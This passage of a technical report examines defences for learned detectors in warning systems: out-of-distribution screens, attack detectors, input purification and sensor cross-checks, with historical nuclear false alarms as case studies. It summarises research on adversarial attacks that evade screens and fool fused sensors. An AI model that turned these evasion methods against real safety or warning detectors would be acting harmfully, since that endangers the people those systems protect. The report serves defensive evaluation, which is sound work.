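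These benchmarks mostly test labelling whole pictures, whereas a smoke or weapon detector has to find an object within a scene. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) tested screens on YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. The maximum class probability identified only 11% of unknown objects as unknown when they resembled the familiar kinds, and 6% when they did not. The energy score identified 3% in both cases, and the best of the three scores compared here identified 17% and 10%. Screens of this type examine only objects that the detector has already marked, so they cannot catch an unknown object that it misses. This may be why the less familiar objects were harder to identify. Such a screen can help to flag a possible false alarm, but may do little about missed objects.

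### Attacks on the screens

An attacker can follow the gradient of the screen's score, as with any other output. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, did this in both directions, making unfamiliar pictures look familiar and familiar ones look unfamiliar. The first attack gets an unfamiliar input accepted. The second causes needless rejections, which an attacker could use to overwhelm the people who review them.

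On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, the first attack reduced the AUROC of the maximum class probability to 3.8% and of the energy score to 3.2%. AUROCs this far below 50% mean that the attacked pictures almost always scored as more familiar than pictures that really were familiar.

Stoica and colleagues' own screen, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of the input, computes a familiarity score for each and takes the median. If the median is high enough to suggest a familiar input, ROSS adds a bonus when the 25 scores are close together, because scores for unfamiliar inputs tend to vary more under noise. The bonus requires a high median because some very unfamiliar inputs get low but very stable scores.

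Under the same attack, the four versions of ROSS had an AUROC between 51% and 59% on CIFAR-10, which is far better than 3% but close to guessing. When set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, they also accepted 82% to 94% of the attacked unfamiliar ones. They did better against smaller changes of 2/255, accepting 51% to 60%, compared with 79% to 94% for the same scores without ROSS. In the main tests, the attack followed the gradient of the underlying score and not of ROSS itself, so these figures may overstate ROSS's robustness. The paper's supplement discusses adaptive attacks.

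Protecting a screen against attacks in one direction can weaken it against attacks in the other. Stoica and colleagues tested an older method, PRO, which alters each input to lower its familiarity score and then uses the lowered score. Adding PRO to one screen for CIFAR-100 reduced its AUROC from 30.4% to 28.4% when the attacker was trying to raise the score. A builder should test against attacks that raise the score and attacks that lower it, even if only one kind seems likely.

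Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) report the most direct test of several screens in *Learning to Verify*. For each screen, they ran an attack that tried to fool the classifier while keeping that screen's score low. They then counted how many of the pictures that fooled the classifier also got past the screen. Besides CIFAR-10, they used SVHN (house numbers) and STL-10 (larger photographs).

| Screen, with a limit set to reject about 5% of unaltered pictures | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
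|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy score | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Distance in feature space | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Disagreement with a second model trained on attacks | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Same second model, with a limit on Euclidean distance instead | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's second model starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on pictures that fool both the classifier and the second model. Without this training, the screen accepted 99.8% of attacked pictures in a test on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.8% with it, so disagreement between two ordinary models gave almost no protection against an informed attacker. The training used one kind of limit on the attacker's changes, and when the attacker used a different one, the Euclidean limit, the protection disappeared on two of the three datasets. Adversarially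 trained detectors have the same weakness.

The method also guides the training pictures towards the internal pattern of the class they imitate. This made the second model more accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, but the version without the guidance caught more attacks. When false rejections were held to a stricter 1%, the full version caught only about 22% to 29% of the attacks that stayed within the per-value limit.

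Attackers may not need to know which score a screen uses. *HALO* (2025) describes an attack on class probabilities that greatly reduced the AUROC of a feature-distance screen, although it was not designed for that screen. The variance test, another simple screen, missed nearly all of the strongest attacks on GenCast, although nobody had optimised them to avoid it.

### Detectors built to catch attacks

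Some screens check specifically for signs of tampering. These screens have had a poor record since *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) showed how to bypass ten of them, but researchers keep proposing new ones.

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) screens pictures in three stages. First, a network judges whether each picture is unaltered or has been altered by one of five types of attack. AEGIS then makes ten changed copies of the picture, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing it, and measures how much the classifier's labels, features and probabilities vary among them. The idea is that an attack depends on a precise pattern, which a blur or a flip disturbs. Finally, a model converts five such measurements into a verdict and an estimate of its own uncertainty, and the system can reject a picture if the uncertainty is too high.

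On small photographs of 200 kinds of object, the AUROC was 96% for a one-step gradient attack and 94% for a multi-step one. It was 91% for patches, 89% for changes to properties such as texture, and 88% for rotations and similar distortions. It fell to 86.5% for a combination of gradient attack and distortion that was not in the training data.

Boughdiri and colleagues report no adaptive attack on AEGIS, meaning one that tries to fool the classifier while keeping AEGIS's own score low. They list such attacks among the remaining risks. Their tests assume an attacker with complete knowledge of the target model, except for some attacks prepared on other classifiers, which assume less knowledge. The random copies would not stop an informed attacker, who could search for a change that works on average over many of them, much as Imgrund and colleagues did with GenCast's random noise.

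The results are therefore evidence about attackers who don't know that AEGIS is there, and such attackers exist. Boughdiri and colleagues also write that they trained the final model only on unaltered pictures, but they don't explain how it then learned to distinguish five types of attack.

Screening also produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. AEGIS's first stage caught 89.6% of attacked pictures and wrongly flagged 3.8% of unaltered ones. If attackers altered one picture in 10,000, only about one flagged picture in 425 would be an attack. At the same 3.8% rate, the screen would reject nearly 400,000 unaltered pictures a day from the Californian cameras.

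Even an adaptive test shows little if the attack is weak. *SpaNN* (2025) presents a patch detector that checks an image for unusually prominent areas at many thresholds. Its developers designed patches to evade it and also tried them on competing detectors. SpaNN kept a higher detection rate than its competitors. Two competitors did much worse than in their own developers' adaptive tests, even though these patches were designed to evade SpaNN.

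Another type of detector examines the sequence of inputs instead of each one separately. An attacker without a copy of the model may have to send hundreds of slightly different versions of the same file or picture, and the detector looks for such runs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that a known adaptive attack could beat its detector only by adding a large amount of noise. The paper argues from its strict detection rule that any other adaptive attack would have to do the same, but it doesn't prove this. The approach suits an online file scanner. It doesn't help if the attacker practises on a private copy of the model, and it would work badly on a fixed camera, which produces long runs of nearly identical pictures even without an attacker.

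### Cleaning the input

The software can also try to repair a suspicious input instead of rejecting it. In the best-known method, *diffusion purification*, the software adds random noise to the picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, as described in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024). The noise covers up the attacker's small, precise changes, and the model then fills in detail typical of its training data. The detector receives the regenerated picture.

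According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the first paper on the method reported high accuracy under attack, 70.64% on CIFAR-10, but a later, more thorough evaluation found that such figures were too high. *FlowPure* (2025) attributes the repeated overestimates to long chains of random steps, which hide the gradient from testers. The strongest attack it cites, DiffHammer, targets the random paths on which cleaning is most likely to fail.

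Proper tests are slow. *NADD* (2026) describes a current procedure that shortens the process for computing the gradient, as Imgrund and colleagues did with GenCast, and averages the attack over 20 random runs. Because this takes so much computation, the test covered only 512 images. With a sample that size, a measured accuracy of 70% could be off by about four percentage points either way.

Cleaning inputs also does little against large changes. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies the two main limitations of existing methods as slowness and weak protection against unrestricted changes. A printed patch is too bold for a little noise to cover, and enough noise to hide it would also hide much of the scene.

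In a warning system, regenerating the input with a diffusion model could remove the event itself. A thin plume on a distant ridge takes up only a few faint pixels, and a model trained mostly on empty hillsides might treat them as noise and remove them. Regeneration might also make a new missile look like a familiar one. Builders should therefore measure how many real events survive regeneration, and keep the original image. They can also run the detector on both versions and treat the input as suspect if the results differ.

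### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that noticing something is wrong with a picture is closely linked to working out what it originally showed, although the first task seems easier. His theorem concerns a classifier that can reject an input instead of labelling it. Such a classifier is robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it.

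From any such system, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never needs to reject and resists changes up to ε/2. Given a possibly altered input x̂, it works as follows:

1. Run the original system on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that input.

Suppose the attacker moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search in the second step will find an accepted input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different input x′ first, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x. The system never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the label of x′ is correct.

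The construction is usually impractical because the search could take an enormous amount of computation. But it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. A robustness claim for a detector at distance ε should therefore be about as surprising as the same claim for an ordinary classifier at ε/2.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector's claimed results were equivalent to a classifier with 75% accuracy under attack, at a distance where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 had not been tested against adaptive attacks, and later attacks broke many of them.

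A buyer can use the same check. If a seller claims that a screened classifier is 90% accurate on CIFAR-10 under changes of 16/255, the claim implies that a classifier without a screen can reach 90% under changes of 8/255. The best model in the RobustBench ranking reaches about 75%, so the buyer should ask how the seller tested the claim.

The proof assumes that the size of a change is a true distance, so that two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, is not a distance in this sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to patch detectors such as SpaNN. The definition also counts every rejected attack as a success for the defender. But in a warning system, an attacker who wants to hide a fire succeeds if the system rejects the picture and nobody looks at it.

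### When unfamiliar inputs cannot be learned

Tramèr's result concerns small deliberate changes. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether a program trained only on familiar data can learn to recognise unfamiliar data. They call the task learnable if, as the number of familiar examples grows, some training method gets ever closer to the best result its type of model can achieve. The same method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

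If any combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is allowed, the task is not learnable. For example, suppose each input is a single number and familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. If the unfamiliar inputs are between 20 and 30, the best rule accepts everything up to 10. If they are instead between 5 and 10, they overlap with half of the familiar ones. When both kinds are equally common, the best rule in this second case rejects everything above 5 and is wrong 25% of the time, while accepting everything up to 10 is wrong 50% of the time. The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so they are identical in both cases, and no amount of them is enough to determine which rule is best.

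Fang and colleagues then considered only cases in which familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap. The task can still be unlearnable if the model has limited flexibility and the number of possible inputs is infinite. The training examples leave gaps, and the model has no way to distinguish a familiar kind of input that was missing from training from something new. For the ordinary type of neural network they studied, the non-overlapping task is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but the model would also have to be able to represent almost any rule, which would make it far more flexible than any real model.

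The other positive results need further restrictions. One applies to a limited number of familiar datasets and requires a single rule that performs close to the best possible on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that the task is learnable for pictures whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones. This fits the benchmark results, in which screens rejected nearly all handwritten digits but accepted many pictures similar to the familiar ones. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting any method to work in every case.

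In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider these results too pessimistic. They let the amount of data required vary from case to case instead of requiring one amount that is enough for all cases, and several of the negative results become positive. The relaxation is reasonable, but a builder still can't use it to tell whether the data collected so far are enough for the case at hand.

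### Why screening is still worthwhile

Both theorems concern worst-case guarantees, but many failures in warning systems are less extreme, such as dirt on a lens, which no one has optimised to look familiar. Fang and colleagues' negative results apply to a screen that has to recognise every possible kind of unfamiliar input. A builder can instead list the likely kinds, such as fog, steam, a failed sensor or a new camera, and measure how many of each the screen catches. The list will be incomplete, but catching the inputs on it is still useful.

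Tramèr's theorem doesn't rule out robust detectors either. Conversely, a classifier that resists changes up to ε/2 can in principle be turned into a detector that resists changes up to ε. The detector would reject any input within ε/2 of another that the classifier labels differently, and would lose some accuracy on unaltered inputs. Rejecting inputs could thus double the size of change that the system withstands, if the people who receive the rejected inputs can deal with them.

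An imperfect screen is most useful where the attacker gets few attempts. Suppose a stadium scanner had a screen as good as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's second model, which accepted about 57% of attacked pictures on CIFAR-10. If each visit were independent, an attacker who came five times would have a 6% chance of never being flagged. The same screen would do little against a malware author who can practise in private.

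A requirement for a screen should state these rates separately: what share of familiar inputs it may reject, what share of real events it may reject, what share of each listed kind of unfamiliar input it must catch, and what share of attacks it must catch when the attacker knows how it works. Conformal calibration can supply the first rate, and also the second if there are enough recorded events. The builder has to measure the others by testing.

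## Checking an alarm against other sensors and physical models

A screen examines only the input that reached the detector, so a false input that looks ordinary can get past it. Another defence is to compare the alarm with evidence the detector did not use. This evidence can be readings from a different kind of sensor, what happened just before and after the alarm, the wider circumstances, or a calculation of what a real event would have produced.

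Confirmation from a sensor that works on a different physical principle is usually the most convincing. Dust can look like smoke on camera, so a second camera would probably confirm the false alarm, but a heat sensor won't because the dust isn't hot.

Checking whether an alarm is consistent over time needs no extra equipment. A real plume grows and drifts with the wind, whereas a smear on the lens stays in the same part of the picture. Suppose responders waited for the once-a-minute detector described earlier to raise two alarms in a row. If its false alarms were independent, this would remove almost all of them. But if one in ten had a cause that lasted into the next minute, about one false alarm every two years would remain. Precision would then rise from 1.8% to only about 16%, even if every real event lasted long enough for the detector to catch it twice.

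Checking an alarm against its context takes little effort, but the context is easy to misread. Smoke from a field where a farmer has a permit to burn stubble is probably harmless. But War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes two American privates who saw more than 50 aircraft on their radar on the morning of 7 December 1941. They tested the equipment, found no fault and reported the sighting. Headquarters told them the planes were friendly bombers, which seemed likelier than an attack because the country was at peace. Within minutes, Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor.

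Comparison with a physical model is the most exact of the four. Once a missile's engine stops, its path through space depends almost entirely on gravity, and six numbers (three for position and three for velocity) determine it. Software can find the path that fits the radar readings best and then add up the remaining errors:

S = Σ (z_i − ẑ_i)² / σ_i²

Here z_i is a reading, ẑ_i is the value the fitted path predicts for it, and σ_i is the sensor's typical error. With 20 readings and independent errors that follow a bell curve, S averages 14 for a real ballistic object and exceeds 29 about 1% of the time. Echoes that jump around at random would give a much larger S.

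Calculating a missile's path can also resolve an alarm when the missile is real. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a memo from a White House military assistant, reports that the possible impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers called a conference and ended it five minutes later, after working out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka. More sensors would only have confirmed that the launch was real.

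### Infrared satellites and radar

American missile warning relies on confirmation from two kinds of sensor, a rule known as *dual phenomenology*. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how it worked at the time. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then detected the missile itself. Sunlight or a fire on the ground might resemble that heat, but neither would produce a radar echo moving along a missile's path.

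Confirming a satellite warning with radar takes time. Satellites would detect a launch soon after it happened, but radar would take minutes to detect missiles from submarines and several minutes longer to detect land-based ones. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which leaves time for both readings, but a missile from a submarine close to the coast may leave very little.

The satellites have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also detect many things that are not threats. In 1979, officers held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings and equipment changes, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Only four events in those 18 months led to a *threat assessment conference*, which brings in senior commanders. Nobody had ever called the next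 level, a *missile attack conference*, which includes the president.

Two of those four events came from sensors. One was the Soviet training launch. The other occurred in October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile, as the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* recounts. The other two of these most serious alarms came from faults in the computers that processed and distributed the warnings, even though those computers were supposed to help officers assess alarms.

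The 2011 operating instruction analysed by Hayes keeps the rule and also calls for "stereo" coverage, in which two infrared satellites view the same area from different angles. This helps locate a missile and identify its type, but both satellites record heat, so a misleading heat source could affect both. The instruction rates a sensor system green if it covers at least 75% of the threat area, so a system could be rated green while a quarter of the area lacks one of the two kinds of evidence.

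### How one shared cause undoes the arithmetic

A second check can transform the once-a-minute detector, which produces about 5.3 false alarms a year and 0.099 true ones. Suppose a different kind of sensor examines each alarm and confirms 95% of the true ones but only one in 1,000 of the false ones. The results per year are:

- Confirmed true alarms: 0.099 × 0.95, or about 0.094.
- Confirmed false alarms: 5.256 / 1,000, or about 0.0053.
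- Precision: 0.094 / (0.094 + 0.0053), or about 95%.

The system would now confirm a false alarm about once in 190 years. In return, it would miss 6% of events instead of 1%.

This calculation assumes that whatever fooled the detector has no effect on the other sensor. Suppose that 1% of false alarms have a cause that always fools both, such as a shared data link that corrupts both sets of readings. These add 0.053 confirmed false alarms a year, ten times as many as the other 99% produce. Precision falls to about 62%, and the system confirms a false alarm about once in 17 years.

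Improving the second sensor barely raises precision. If it confirmed only one in 10,000 of the false alarms that don't have a cause affecting both sensors, precision would rise from 62% to 64%. Halving the share of false alarms that do have such a cause would raise it to 75%. A builder should therefore buy a separate data link or power supply before a better sensor.

That 1% is hard to measure from experience. Fifty false alarms would take more than nine years to accumulate. If none of them fooled both sensors, the true share could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level, which would give a precision of about 23%. The builder therefore has to look for common causes directly, by listing everything the sensors share: power, clocks, software, weather, training data and the people who maintain them. In ShakeAlert's false alert for Nevada, for example, one communications fault affected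 three seismometers.

Alarms that the second sensor rejects still deserve some attention. If the two sensors' errors have no common cause, about one in 1,060 of these alarms is true. That is too few to justify a response if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but enough if a miss is 10,000 times as bad.

### The false alarms of 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet attack, with a stated certainty of 99.9% according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, and an automatic check against a table of the moon's position would have been enough to flag the error. An attack also made little sense that day because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, as a press account collected by the National Security Archive points out. The archive's *The 3 A.M.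 Phone Call* (2012) reports that officers quickly understood the alarm was false.

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a mass attack. The false data came from software that simulated a Soviet attack to test the computers of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but investigators never established exactly what happened. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault.

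Officers found that this alarm was false by checking the sensors. Another document from the National Security Archive contains a partly legible official account, apparently of this incident. According to that account, officers at two command posts noticed anomalies in less than 60 seconds because they received some sensor readings directly. They also checked with the radar stations, which had detected nothing. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, it took six minutes to decide that there was no attack. By then, ten fighters had taken off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote that the national security adviser was one minute from calling the president when he heard that other warning systems showed no launches.

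Three more false alarms followed within two weeks in 1980. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described them to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| | Missiles shown at Strategic Air Command | Missiles shown at the Pentagon | Missiles shown at the alternate command centre | Time until the bomber alert ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | none reported | 9,000 | no alert; display lasted 6 seconds |
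| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, after 12 minutes | none reported | 33 minutes |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | 17 minutes |

NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random.

Hart and Goldwater list three observations that led officers to reject the alarms within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. On 3 June, one display also showed 220 missiles as having already landed. The alarm therefore failed comparisons with another sensor, with the expected pattern over time, between copies of the same message, and with physical reality.

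The alert still lasted half an hour, because ending the response took longer than rejecting the alarm. Within two minutes, Strategic Air Command had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, because its duty officer had instructions to alert them at any sign of a missile attack. An officer at the Pentagon then called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Calling the conference also set off routine precautions, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

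After 3 June, engineers installed software to catch the error if it happened again, but the software did not stop the alarm on 6 June. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. It also changed the format of the test messages and added a screen that showed what it was sending to others. Until then, NORAD's own display had received its data by another route, so staff could see that there was no attack but could not see that their computer was reporting one. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD also built a separate test centre for $16 million so that nobody would have to test software on the live system.

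On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov rejected a five-missile alarm from a Soviet satellite. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds looked like the exhaust of rising missiles. Petrov had no other sensor to confirm the alarm at first, because ground radars can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, yet he decided within minutes. Judging this alarm depended more on context than judging the other three, and he could have been wrong.

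Officials disagreed about how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to starting a nuclear war, because people had assessed the errors correctly and a launch would have required many more steps. GAO auditors told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true if the first statement refers to missiles and the second to bombers. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, raises a worse possibility. If the Soviet Union had tested missiles during one of the false alarms, the sensors would have shown real launches, and officers might have taken them as confirmation of the alarm.

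### From faulty computers to learned detectors

None of these alarms involved machine learning, and some resemble the likely failures of a learned detector more than others. In 1979 and 1980, the errors arose in computers downstream of the sensors, and officers caught them because some sensor readings bypassed those computers. Bypassing a learned detector in the same way would help if it misreads good data, provided that people can still see and understand the data. It would not help much against an adversarial input, because the attacker's change is already in the readings.

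The alarms of 1960 and 1983 are closer parallels to a learned detector receiving an out-of-distribution input, because each time the sensor worked and recorded a real signal from a source its designers had not allowed for. Neural networks also often give unfamiliar inputs very high scores, similar to the 99.9% certainty in 1960.

Four cases can't show how often such comparisons succeed. Historians know about these alarms because somebody exposed them in time, and nobody had designed them to survive a comparison. An attacker would not have shown a different number of missiles at each command post. The cases are better evidence about which parts of a system fail together, and they are a good reason to give the people who check alarms data that does not pass through the detector.

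A second kind of sensor can't always show whether an alarm is false either. In January 1995, a large weather rocket launched off the coast of Norway looked on Russian radars like the start of an American attack. President Boris Yeltsin said that it led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). An infrared satellite could have confirmed the launch, because the rocket was real, but only the rocket's path or prior notice of the launch could show that it was harmless.

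### Attacks on fused sensors

How the system combines its sensors determines whether an attacker has to fool all of them. Suppose a car adds a score from its camera to a score from its lidar and reports an obstacle if the total is above zero. An empty road scores −0.6 on each, for a total of −1.2. An attacker who can raise the camera's score by 2.0 brings the total to 0.8, and the car reports an obstacle even though the lidar readings haven't changed.

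If the car instead requires a positive score from each sensor, this attack fails, but hiding an obstacle becomes easy. If a real obstacle scores 0.6 on both sensors, lowering the camera's score by 2.0 is enough to stop the report. Many learned systems feed both kinds of data into a single network, with no explicit rule for how much each one counts. A tester can find out by attacking one sensor at a time and measuring how often the combined verdict changes.

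The lidar attacks described earlier fit this pattern, since hiding an object from the lidar caused a collision only where the fusion relied mainly on lidar. A second sensor can also expose an attack. In the *D-SLAMSpoof* experiments, the motion sensors did this because false laser echoes do not change the acceleration they measure.

An attacker may be able to fool two sensors at once even if they work on different physical principles. A camera and a lidar both respond to an object's shape and surface, so someone who can choose the shape can try to fool both. A heat sensor and a camera respond to fewer of the same things, though a bonfire would set off both. The builder should ask what single action would affect every sensor and how much it would cost an attacker.

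Checking consistency over time makes it harder to fake an alarm. A fabricated missile has to follow a physically possible path from reading to reading, and every sensor that should detect it must do so at the right moment. An attacker who adds false readings without knowing the sensor's position and timing will usually produce large errors in the formula for S, but one who knows both can use the laws of motion to calculate a path that fits perfectly.

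Attackers can also manipulate the context in which an alarm is judged. War on the Rocks describes how an enemy might persuade officers that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere was a meteorite, or cause so many false alarms beforehand that they hesitate to report a real attack. Falcone and colleagues propose that a president could order a delayed retaliation and cancel it if the warning proved false. They consider the proposal's main weakness to be a convincing false signal in several warning systems at once. The delay would give time for more comparisons, but these would help only if communications survived long enough to cancel the order.

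### Events that never raise an alarm

A check triggered by an alarm can expose a fabricated event but cannot find a suppressed one. If an attacker hides a missile from the once-a-minute detector, no one will have a reason to consult the second sensor, even if it clearly detected the missile. Falcone and colleagues think a major nuclear power is more likely to hide a real attack, while a smaller state or a terrorist group is more likely to fake one. A system that only checks alarms would therefore be weakest against the most capable opponent.

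Requiring sensors to agree has a similar effect. Adding sensors can lower the chance of a report if the software waits for several of them to agree, a problem the article in War on the Rocks calls "the silent sensor syndrome." The table assumes three independent sensors that each catch 90% of events and raise a false alarm once in 100,000 minutes.

| Sensors that must agree | Events caught | Events caught if an attacker blinds one sensor | Ordinary false alarms |
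|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 99% | 16 a year |
| Any two | 97.2% | 81% | one in 6,300 years |
| All three | 72.9% | none | practically none |

Requiring two out of three sensors to agree looks like a good compromise, although a cause that affects several sensors at once could produce far more false alarms than the table shows. The rule would also fall short of the earlier example requirement of detecting 90% of events when an attacker controls one sensor. Each sensor would have to detect about 95% of events to meet that requirement.

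An attacker who can make one sensor constantly report a detection also weakens two-out-of-three voting. A false alarm from either of the other sensors would then be enough to trigger the alarm, which would happen about ten times a year.

The second sensor can find suppressed events only if it is in use while the detector is silent. The simplest way to do this is to let either sensor raise an alarm. But a sensor that wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000 may also react to one in 1,000 quiet minutes. With 525,600 minutes in a year, it would produce about 526 false alarms a year by itself. The builder could set a stricter threshold for alarms that only this sensor raises, but it would then catch fewer events.

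In *continuous checking*, the software compares the sensors every minute and sends disagreements to a reviewer, without raising an alarm. This replaces the 526 false alarms with about ten reviews a week. In a *random audit*, a reviewer examines the second sensor's record for a random sample of silent minutes. The next table assumes that reviewers recognise 90% of real events and confirm one false report in 100, and that the stricter threshold still detects 80% of events.

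| Arrangement | Hidden events caught | False alarms added per year |
|---|---|---|
| Check only after an alarm | none | none |
| Either sensor can raise an alarm | 95% | about 526 |
| Either sensor, with a stricter threshold for the second | 80% | about 5 |
| Continuous checking with review | 86% | about 5 |
| Random audit of 1% of minutes, for an event that lasts one minute | under 1% | about one in 20 years |
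| The same audit, for an event visible for ten hours | at least 85% | about one in 20 years |

Random audits work better for long events than for short ones. If each minute has a 1% chance of being audited, an audit will almost certainly take place during a ten-hour wildfire, but on average only after the fire has burned for about 100 minutes. The same audits would catch a 30-minute missile flight about a quarter of the time at best, and often too late. Continuous checking is better for short events, but it requires someone to be available to review any disagreement immediately.

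Messages sent to test a communication line can themselves cause false alarms. NORAD sent test messages constantly so that command posts could check that the line worked, since a post that receives nothing can't tell whether all is well or the line is dead. The false alarms of June 1980 occurred because a test message differed from an attack warning only in a few digits. Changing one component's output should therefore not be enough to turn a test signal into a warning, and NORAD's new format followed that principle.

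### When the learned model is usually right

It is hard to check a learned model against a physical one when the learned model has the better record. Suppose two models predict whether a storm will reach a city. The learned model is right 95% of the time, the physical model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They would disagree in 23% of cases, and the learned model would be right in 83% of those. Always following the physical model when they disagree would lower accuracy from 95% to 80%.

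An attack changes these odds. Suppose an attacker alters some of the inputs, and the learned model is wrong on all of them while the physical model is unaffected. Once about 16% of inputs are altered, the physical model is more likely to be right when the two disagree. But attackers choose their targets, and they may alter almost nothing for years and then attack the one forecast that would cause a city to be evacuated. The learned model's average record is little help in judging that forecast.

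The European weather centre runs a learned model alongside its physical simulation, but if both start from the same estimate of the atmosphere, a false observation affects both. Comparing their forecasts could still help detect changes like those that misled GenCast, which were computed for that model and would probably disturb a physical simulation less. This would need to be tested before forecasters rely on it. To check the starting estimate itself, they need observations that neither model has used.

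Some conflicts are easy to settle because one of the outputs is impossible. If a computer reports that 220 missiles have landed but there has been no explosion, operators can reject the report without knowing which computer is more reliable. But physical models also contain assumptions. A model that assumes a ballistic path will produce a large S for a missile that can steer, just as it does for scattered false echoes. The system should report such an object as unexplained, because treating it as false would hide the kind of new weapon that a learned detector may also fail to recognise.

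In most other cases, the builder can choose a response without deciding which model is right, by looking up what happened in past disagreements of the same kind and applying the cost rule to each possible response. Suppose that when only the physical model predicted a hurricane, one arrived 10% of the time. If opening shelters is worthwhile at a probability of 5% and evacuation at 50%, the city should open the shelters and wait for the next forecast. Strategic Air Command treated warnings similarly, starting bomber engines on ambiguous data but leaving any decision to attack until much later. After June 1980, its officers usually had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's before even starting the engines.

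The record of disagreements is also useful for spotting unusual events. If the two models normally disagree about one forecast a week and then disagree about five in an hour, something has changed, even if nobody yet knows which model is wrong. The cause may be an attack, a broken instrument or unusual weather, and the stored readings from before the change are the place to start looking.

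## Deciding which alarms reach people, and how

Screens, second sensors and physical models all leave some cases that software can't settle, and most of those go to a person. The builder has to decide which cases to send, how many people will handle them and what those people will see. A mistake at this stage can waste good work done earlier. In October 2025, police in Maryland handcuffed a teenager because of a gun alarm that trained reviewers had correctly cancelled about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

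### Measuring abstention

Researchers describe a system that can abstain by its *coverage*, which is the share of inputs it decides itself, and its error rate on those inputs. Suppose a smoke detector makes 80 errors on 1,000 test pictures. The builder ranks the pictures by the detector's confidence and lets it abstain on the lowest-ranked ones.

| Pictures the system decides | Errors among them | Error rate among decided cases |
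|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |
| 900 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 700 | 14 | 2.0% |
| 500 | 9 | 1.8% |

Passing the first 100 pictures to people removes half the errors. Passing 500 pictures instead of 300 removes only five more errors, which is probably not worth the extra work. If the confidence scores carried no information, the error rate would stay at about 8% however often the system abstained.

Abstention does little against the confident errors that an attacker tries to cause. If someone alters 20 of the pictures so that the detector is confidently wrong about them, the error rate in the last row rises from 1.8% to 5.8%. The builder should therefore plot the curve for attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. Pictures with and without smoke also need separate curves, just as they need separate limits in a screen.

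### What a builder can guarantee when training data are corrupt

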